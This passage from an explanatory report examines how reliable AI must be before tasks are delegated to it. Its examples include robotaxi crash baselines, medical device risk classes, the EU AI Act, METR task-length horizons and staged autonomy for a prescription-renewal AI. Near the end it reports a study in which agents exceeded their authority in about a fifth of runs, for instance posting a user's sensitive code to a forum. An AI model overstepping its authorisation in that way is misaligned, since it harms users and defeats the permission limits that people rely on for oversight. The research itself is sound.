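A human baseline depends heavily on location. After Waymo's adjustments, drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and drivers in Phoenix have 1.95. A robotaxi with three per million miles would have less than half the San Francisco rate but about 50% more than the Phoenix rate. For this reason, Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

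Comparing an AI with careful people is harder than comparing it with average ones. Police reports can show how many drunk drivers crashed, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk, so there is no reliable crash rate for sober drivers. Waymo instead compares its software in simulated conflicts with a model of an unimpaired driver watching the hazard. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Those newer cars have fewer claims than average, but using them as the benchmark changed the result little. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general.

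When a system's lead is smaller, whether it passes could depend on which reviewers it is compared with. Suppose the renewal reviewers miss 1% of hazardous requests when they are fresh and 4% at the end of a long shift, and a third of the requests arrive late in the shift. An AI that misses 1.5% would do better than the tired reviewers and the overall average of 2%, but worse than the fresh reviewers. Replacing everyone with the AI would reduce the network's misses from 20 a year to 15, while using it only at the end of the shift would reduce them to about 12.

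An AI could also be compared with a person who uses it. MASAI compared double reading with reading by AI and, usually, one radiologist. It didn't test AI with two radiologists for every woman, which might have found more cancers but would have saved no work. An arrangement that uses AI can therefore beat the current one and still be less safe than another available option.

Sometimes there is no human to compare with. Lång and colleagues note that many countries are short of breast radiologists, so a hospital may be choosing between AI support and a single reader. One reader finds about 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 people than two do. Similarly, a patient who can't get any doctor to look at a renewal request goes without the drug. An AI that missed 5% of hazardous requests might still do more good than harm for such patients.

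This flexibility is also a weakness, because the organisation that wants to delegate often controls the baseline. If the clinic network halved the time its reviewers spent on each request and their miss rate rose to 4%, an AI that missed 4% would qualify to replace them. The British standard of a careful and competent driver is less prone to this problem, because it doesn't fall when actual drivers get worse.

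### Fewer errors, but different ones

Even a fair comparison of totals can hide errors that people wouldn't make. A human reviewer might miss a drug interaction because they were tired or rushed, while an AI might miss it because it misread a scanned letter that any doctor would have understood. Waymo's cars never drive drunk, but they can stop where a human driver would have moved on, and a whole fleet may do so at once. A stop that blocks a street without causing a crash doesn't appear in the crash rates.

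Comparing rates also assumes that the AI replaces a person, but it may add to total activity instead. At Waymo's present injury rate, each human-driven mile it replaced would offset the injuries from more than five robotaxi miles. But if its passengers would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, their trips replace no driving, and any crashes are extra. Waymo's argument that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80% is therefore not quite right. The British law covers such added trips with its separate aim of making the roads safer overall.

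Harm can also move from one group to another. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hazardous requests come from patients with kidney disease, and the reviewers miss 2 of those and 18 of the rest. An AI that missed 10 of the kidney patients' requests and 5 of the others would cut the total from 20 to 15, but kidney patients would be five times as likely to have a hazard missed as they were with the reviewers. The AI would still meet an overall standard such as GAMAB and have a positive balance of risks.

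Supporters of the comparative rule can answer that the total still falls, and that keeping the reviewers would harm more people in the other group. They can also amend the rule to require that the AI do no worse for any major group. That would protect the kidney patients, but checking it would take much longer. The group makes only 100 hazardous requests a year, and an AI exactly as good as the reviewers would still miss five or more of them in about one year in 20. In the meantime, the network could leave the kidney patients' requests with the reviewers and give the AI the rest.

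## Ask for more evidence in higher risk classes

The clinic network needs a test that compares the AI with the network's reviewers, and the company selling the AI will often have run that test. Medical device regulators therefore focus on the test. They sort products into risk classes by how much harm a wrong output could do. They ask for more evidence and more outside checking in the higher classes, but they don't set a maximum error rate for any class.

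Suppose two companies each report that their AI misses 1% of hazardous requests. The first company's AI missed 2 of 200 from one clinic, and the company's own staff decided what counted as a miss. The second company's AI missed 10 of 1,000 from ten clinics, and outside doctors decided what counted. The 95% confidence intervals extend to about 3.6% for the first AI and 1.8% for the second, so only the second company has shown that its AI misses less than the reviewers' 2%. A regulator might accept the smaller test for software that sorts appointment requests and insist on the larger one for renewals.

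A single error rate would suit some products in a class and not others. In the MASAI breast screening trial, two radiologists working without AI caught 73.8% of cancers. A rule that medical software must catch 98% of dangerous cases would exclude a cancer detector that beats those radiologists. But an AI that caught only 73.8% of hazardous renewals would miss 262 a year, compared with the reviewers' 20. Without a fixed rate, though, a company can't tell in advance what score will be good enough, and a buyer can't infer from the class how often a product fails.

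### Three classes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices, including software, into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Every manufacturer has to register its devices and report harmful incidents, and most Class I devices need nothing more before sale. The others reach the market by three main routes, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes. The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers AI devices up to 2024:

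| Route | Kind of device | What the manufacturer has to show | Median review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | Low or moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 134 days |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | Safety and effectiveness of the new type | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 349 days |

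FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that a device's class depends partly on how well its manufacturer can control the risk. If the renewal AI is a device and nothing similar is on sale, its manufacturer would probably try the De Novo route, arguing that a fixed drug list and compulsory referrals to a doctor keep the risk moderate. If the FDA disagreed, the AI would be in Class III. If it agreed, later competitors could use the 510(k) route and show only that their products were equivalent to the first.

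The AI may not count as a device, because Congress has excluded software that makes recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them. An AI that recommends renewals to a doctor might meet that condition, but one that approves renewals by itself can't. The clinic network could therefore bring the AI under device law by removing the doctor, even if the model and its miss rate stayed the same.

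Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told the technology news site IT Brief UK that states could regulate a system that renews prescriptions, because it works as a practitioner and states regulate the practice of medicine. The FDA could still treat the system as a device.

In January 2026 the FDA narrowed its oversight of clinical decision support software. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

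The new guidance also exempts some risk scores from FDA review. A program can estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor without review, but it needs review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger can't tell where the FDA draws the line between the two. They support lighter rules for low-risk software but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

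Software for patients gets no such exemption. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing device policies still apply to it. The agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing the guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a more detailed scheme in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's output:

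| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. An output counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if it guides the next step, such as which test to order, and as informing care if it only adds background.

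An AI that approves renewals by itself is treating patients. It would be in category III for a serious condition and category IV for a critical one, which might include a clotting disorder that could kill the patient without the right drug. If a doctor made each decision and the AI only guided it, the categories would drop to II and III.

The matrix leaves out how often the software is wrong and how many patients it serves, so an AI that misses 0.1% of hazardous requests is in the same category as one that misses 10%. This is deliberate, because the regulator uses the category to decide how thoroughly the company must measure the miss rate, and so has to choose the category before knowing that rate.

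### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors the body has its own rules, and all other software is in class I. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, says that under this wording almost no medical software is in class I.

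The class determines who examines the evidence. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. From class IIa upwards, they need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices for the EU. The notified body can examine the technical files of a sample of a company's class IIa and IIb devices, but it examines every class III device. Manufacturers must also run a clinical investigation for a class III device unless an exception applies.

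Read literally, Rule 11 puts the renewal AI in class III because a missed drug interaction "may" kill someone, however rare such deaths are. But the EU's official guidance interprets Rule 11 using the international matrix, which would put an AI that renews drugs for serious but not critical conditions in class IIb. The company's choice of drugs could therefore determine whether it has to run a clinical investigation.

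The European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 in December 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission wants to match the classes more closely to clinical risk and to the international matrix. A Commission official told RAPS that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

Lawyers disagree about how the proposal would affect software classes. Baker McKenzie expects some software to move into lower classes and no longer need a notified body (*The EU’s 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations*, 2025). Solicitors Journal expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above (*EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*). The trade association COCIR objects that "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation (*Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11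 for medical device software*). If a company can describe the same output either way, it can lower the software's class by rewriting the description.

### Software safety classes

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, sorts software into three classes. Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk. Class B software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of minor injury at worst, and class C software could contribute to an unacceptable risk of serious injury or death.

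To choose the class, engineers assume that the software will fail, so a low measured failure rate doesn't lower the class. Since a 2015 amendment, they can consider safeguards outside the software, including a separate program or a clinical procedure. Without any safeguard, the renewal AI is in class C. If doctors check every request, the risk stays at its present level of one serious harm a year even if the AI misses every hazard. If the manufacturer can justify that risk as acceptable, the AI drops to class A. Otherwise, it stays in class C.

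The class mainly determines how much development work the company has to document. All classes need written requirements and testing of the whole system. Class B also requires a software architecture and checks on individual units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. None of this shows how many hazardous requests the AI misses. A detailed design of each unit is also hard to write for a neural network.

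The four schemes give the renewal AI quite different results:

| Scheme | AI approves renewals alone | Doctor decides, AI recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US device law | Probably Class II, otherwise Class III | Possibly outside device law |
| International matrix | III or IV | II or III |
| EU Rule 11 | III if read literally, possibly IIb under the guidance | III if read literally, possibly IIa or IIb under the guidance |
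| IEC 62304 | C | A or C, depending on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The labels aren't interchangeable. An American Class II device and a European class IIb device can have the same code but face very different reviews. Class C refers to a level of development work and doesn't give permission to sell.

### How AI devices have reached the market

The FDA has authorised nearly all AI medical devices through one route, 510(k). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created new device categories in which the FDA later authorised 181 devices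 through 510(k).

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of the devices listed by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and 30 of those trials were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data. Only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They found registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they could have missed any trials that weren't linked there.

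The clinical evidence for AI medical devices is usually weaker than a randomised trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half the devices it examined, while a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

These figures don't prove that the FDA asked for too little. About a quarter of the authorisations in Alshahrani's count were for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, and a program that removes noise from a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues also note that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. But their main criticism is hard to dismiss. If each device only has to match an earlier one, and that one had little clinical evidence, a line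 of products can reach patients without anyone testing whether they help.

Recalls offer a rough check on whether more evidence before clearance prevents problems later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

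A later study is less conclusive. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared 903 devices and found recalls for 7.8% of those without clinical studies and 2.6% of those with them. The gap shrank after they accounted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Including hardware seemed to matter more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone software.

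Recalls also don't measure how often devices fail, because someone has to notice a fault and trace it to the device first. That is easier for a scanner that overheats than for a program that occasionally overlooks a tumour. The two studies somewhat support asking for clinical evidence, but they can't show how much each class should need.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act extends risk classes beyond medicine. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. This rule would make the renewal AI high-risk in class IIa or above, but not in class I. The Act also lists high-risk stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, with exceptions for some minor tasks.

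Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose but gives no figure for any use. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The choice of measure matters because even the program that approves every renewal could declare 99% accuracy.

The Act requires less independent assessment than device law does. For most of the listed stand-alone uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. A company could therefore decide that its own recruitment software is accurate enough, although market regulators could challenge that decision later.

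These accuracy duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the high-risk rules were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices may never come under Article 15 directly. According to Medical Device Network, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove them from the Act's high-risk scope and leave their AI requirements to device law.

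### Products without a single purpose

All these classes depend on what the product is for, but a general-purpose assistant can summarise a contract, plan a holiday and advise someone to stop taking a blood thinner. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that it may struggle to classify a generative AI device if its intended use isn't clear. It gave the example of software meant to summarise a medical appointment that generates a diagnosis nobody had discussed.

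If assistants were classified by the worst thing anyone might use them for, almost all of them would fall in the highest risk class, even when used for something like planning a holiday. But a company could avoid review by not stating a purpose if the classification depended on the purpose it stated.

The usual reply is to classify the deployment instead of the model. The same language model could power an appointment scheduler that needs no medical review and a renewal system that needs a great deal. The FDA took this approach in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency would evaluate the finished product as the company intends to deploy it, "not the foundation model standing alone". (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared.)

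The paper would grade each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error are. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed streptococcal infection would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The evidence could come from five kinds of study, in rising order of rigour:

- tests on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the AI runs but doctors don't see its outputs
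- trials with actors playing patients
- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- prospective studies

For the renewal AI, a year of shadow deployment would cover about 1,000 hazardous requests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how companies should derive the standards a product has to pass. The FDA's paper is only a request for comments and has no legal force.

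The approach works best when a company narrows the deployment. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. This division of work may be why the Congressional Research Service still wrote in June 2026 that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

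Classifying risk by intended use is harder when nobody has set up a particular deployment. If a clinic connects a general assistant to its prescription system, the clinic has given it a medical purpose and may take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. If a patient at home asks the same assistant about a blood thinner, no clinic has given it that purpose. American law lets the FDA infer intended use from a product's design and distribution as well as from the company's statements, but people can still dispute the intended use of an assistant that answers almost anything.

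Even a narrow product can drift outside its class during a conversation. The FDA paper therefore proposes testing whether a product stays within its stated purpose when users push it, and also counts needless refusals as failures. If a patient could persuade the renewal AI to recommend a new drug, the AI would fail even if the drug was a good choice.

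## Widen autonomy in steps

The clinic network could start by letting the AI draft recommendations for its reviewers, then let it approve the simplest renewals on its own, and add harder ones as results come in. Supporters of this approach would extend an AI system's authority only after it has proved reliable with less, so that its early mistakes happen where they do little harm. A gradual start also lets the network measure how often the AI misses hazards among the network's own patients, which a vendor's test can't do.

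### Levels of autonomy

The engineering society SAE grades the automation of road vehicles from 0 to 5 in a standard called J3016:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
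| 4 | System | System | System, under set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, anywhere |

None of these levels includes a failure rate. A car that drives itself around one city is at Level 4 however often it crashes. But the level does determine what happens when the system fails. If a Level 2 system overlooks a pedestrian, the driver may still brake, but at Level 4 nobody will. A regulator who wants to allow Level 4 cars therefore needs a separate safety standard, such as Britain's comparison with careful and competent drivers.

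Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a similar scale for AI agents, with levels that depend on the user's role. The last column applies it to the renewal case:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Prescription renewals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | The doctor decides and asks the AI to look up interactions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The AI drafts a decision and the doctor edits it |
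| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for advice | The AI handles the request and asks the doctor about unclear points |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when stuck or before important actions | The AI renews routine drugs and the doctor signs off risky ones |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | The doctor can read the logs and switch the AI off |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which would be the patient here. In the table, the user is instead the doctor, because the doctor's involvement protects the patient.

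On this scale, autonomy is a design choice and doesn't follow from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. Feng and colleagues consider Level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and Level 4 to large numbers of minor decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and surroundings. To find that level, testers would first run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until its success rate reached a threshold. They leave the threshold open, so the same agent could qualify for Level 5 if the required success rate were 90% but only for Level 3 if it were 99%.

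Later frameworks have the same gap. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones, but that principle doesn't give a clinic a number to test against. The framework traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

### What to limit at each step

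A level of autonomy describes only how much people take part in a task. Tomašev and colleagues list other features that affect how safe a task is to delegate, including how long it takes, what it costs, whether it can be undone and how easy the result is to check. The person delegating can restrict most of these.

Restrictions such as a spending limit reduce the reliability an agent needs. Suppose a purchasing agent saves $20 of staff time on each good order and can lose the full price of a bad one. By the break-even rule, L/(G + L), an agent that can spend $2,000 an order has to succeed 99% of the time. With a limit of $200 it has to succeed 91% of the time, and with a limit of $20 only half the time. The company can start with the low limit and raise it as the success rate becomes clearer.

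Permissions work in a similar way. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, sort an agent's possible actions into three tiers and illustrate them with a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge:

- Autonomous: the system may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists.
- Advisory: it may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them.
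- Prohibited: it may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, whatever anyone tells it.

Their policy also includes stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. For example, the discharge system has to stop if chart data are still missing after two hours. Whenever the developer upgrades the model, the hospital has to test again that the system respects the tiers.

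Before any of this, Arora and colleagues want the team to justify using an agent at all. The hospital has to commit in advance to a measurable gain, such as 20% fewer delays and medication-list errors over 90 patients. The team could see a drop in delays over 90 patients but would learn little about rare dangers. If the system made a serious medication error in 1 discharge in 100, the team would have a 40% chance of seeing none. Arora and colleagues drew on the advice of two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested the scheme on real systems.

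Reversibility needs to be considered separately because human approval doesn't make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that approval depends on how people set up the oversight, while reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to undo in practice. For example, a doctor's approval of a prescription doesn't make the medication easier to take back once the patient has swallowed it. A delay can help, though. If the pharmacy held every AI renewal for a day, the network could cancel a bad one during that time with almost no effort.

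### Task length and reliability

Limiting task length is attractive for AI agents because they fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and agents are often several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

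Few people would delegate important work to a system that fails half the time, so they need to know how much shorter the tasks must be. The simplest assumption is that failures strike at a constant rate, like punctures on a uniformly rough road. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/H), and the longest task with a success rate of p is

t = H × log₂(1/p)

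For a 27-hour horizon, this gives 8.7 hours at 80%, about 23 minutes at 99% and about 2 minutes at 99.9%.

On this assumption, cutting a 27-hour job into two-minute pieces helps only if a person or a program checks the work between pieces and corrects it. Without those checks, the agent still has to complete about 700 pieces in a row, and its chance of doing so is still one half.

METR's own results suggest that the real limits are tighter. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the second figure at 44 minutes. METR doesn't assume a constant rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task doubles in length. For GPT-5,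 the two figures imply a fall of about 43% per doubling. Applying that slope to a 27-hour horizon gives much shorter tasks:

| Required success rate | Longest task if failures strike at a constant rate | Longest task with GPT-5's slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

Borrowing a slope from an older model is rough, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give some support for it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks and found that a single slope for all the systems generally predicted results better than a separate slope for each.

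They also found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as the time a human would need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Shortening a task from 30 minutes to 3 therefore improves reliability much less than shortening one from 5 hours to 30 minutes. Both 99% limits in the table fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, so neither is a safe basis for a rule.

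Length is also a poor guide to which tasks an agent will fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about 1 task in 64. Learning which kinds of task GPT-5 can do would help more than limiting it to shorter tasks.

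METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it. Even the published horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

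How far to widen autonomy also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons for visual computer tasks had been 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that has proved reliable enough for longer coding tasks may therefore not be ready for longer tasks that depend on judgement.

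The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation for September gave leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes by that ratio. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are. A company could measure how reliable agents are for its own purposes by recording their success rates on its own tasks.

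### Building confidence from limited use

Operators often run a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini turned this habit into a calculation for self-driving cars, which they call confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, the operator makes a cautious estimate of the chance that the system will get through the next stretch of use without failing. Safe operation raises that estimate and so supports wider use (summarised in Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

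A simplified version for the clinic network might deal with an error that should never happen, such as renewing a drug despite a recorded severe allergy. Suppose the network is 90% confident that its AI has no fault that could cause this. If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it would strike. After n such cases without a failure, the chance of getting through the next m safely is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ]

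where x is the failure rate if the fault exists. The network doesn't know x, so it uses the value that gives the lowest chance of success. After 1,000 safe cases, the result is at least 99.6% for the next 100, 97.4% for the next 1,000 and 92.7% for the next 10,000. With no record at all, it would be 90% for any of them, because the fault might strike at once. The network can therefore keep the risk of each stage low by making the stage small compared with the record behind it.

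Staging doesn't remove the fault, and the AI may still have a 10% chance of eventually failing. But a frequent fault is likely to appear while few patients are exposed, and the network can then reduce the AI's authority. The method also needs a sound reason for the initial 90%, and an update to the model can make its past record weaker evidence.

The record also has to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that without it, even someone who interprets the record cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For example, a clinic that recorded only how often doctors disagreed with the AI couldn't tell missed hazards from needless referrals.

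Utah's prescription pilot has stages but no such calculation. Suppose each patient makes one request and 1% of requests are hazardous, as in the invented case. The first stage, with 250 patients, would include two or three hazardous requests. An AI that missed 10% of hazards would have a 78% chance of finishing that stage without a miss. It would have a 29% chance of getting through both that stage and the next 1,000 patients, whose renewals physicians check only afterwards, without a miss.

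These stages limit harm better than they measure reliability. Even an AI that missed every hazard would let through only about 10 in the second stage, causing half a serious harm on average. If it handled all the clinic network's requests, it would cause 50 serious harms a year. Utah could learn more from each stage by ending it after a set number of hazardous requests instead of a set number of patients.

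Companies that use AI agents seem to have become more cautious about the last step, letting an agent's work take effect without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about letting changes to live software or systems go ahead based on automated tests alone. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share whose organisations allowed some of these changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed them for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were preparing to. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

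The August survey had only 140 respondents, and the two surveys used different groups of volunteers. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The surveys don't show why, but one possible reason is that tests before release had missed problems. Of the August respondents whose organisations ran such tests, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed them and then caused a failure that customers saw.

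### Agents that exceed their authority

Limits on spending or permissions protect people only if the agent stays within them. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether agents do (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum.

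The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, and combinations that completed more tasks didn't overstep any less. Anyone who widens autonomy on the basis of success rates could therefore give more authority to an agent that regularly exceeds what it already has. The network would have to count unauthorised actions separately, including harmless ones.

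More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping. Agents also didn't reliably hold back when overstepping would do direct harm. They overstepped in 17.9% of those runs and 20.8% of matched runs without such harm, a gap that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in their surroundings did (17.6%).

The 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, which probably raises the rate. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also limited to five minutes, and the user was simulated.

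Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents asked in about 32% of runs. If the renewal AI consulted a doctor that often, at $12 a time, the consultations would cost the network about $380,000 a year.

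Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so their results apply to limits that exist only as instructions. The clinic network could enforce many of its limits in software. If the AI had no access to the system for prescribing new drugs, it couldn't prescribe one, however a patient phrased the request. Other limits are harder to enforce this way. The AI needs to read a patient's notes to check for kidney disease, and the same access would let it read everything else in them.

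## Refuse some delegations at any reliability

The clinic network might stop its AI from prescribing new drugs because the AI isn't good enough at it yet, in which case the block should end once the AI improves. But if the network's reason is that only a doctor should start a patient on a drug, the block should stay even if the AI never makes a mistake.

To distinguish tasks we wouldn't delegate yet from tasks we would never delegate, we can imagine a system that never fails. It would pass the break-even rule however large the possible loss, so anyone who would still refuse to delegate to it is objecting to something other than its errors.

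### Someone to answer for the decision

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

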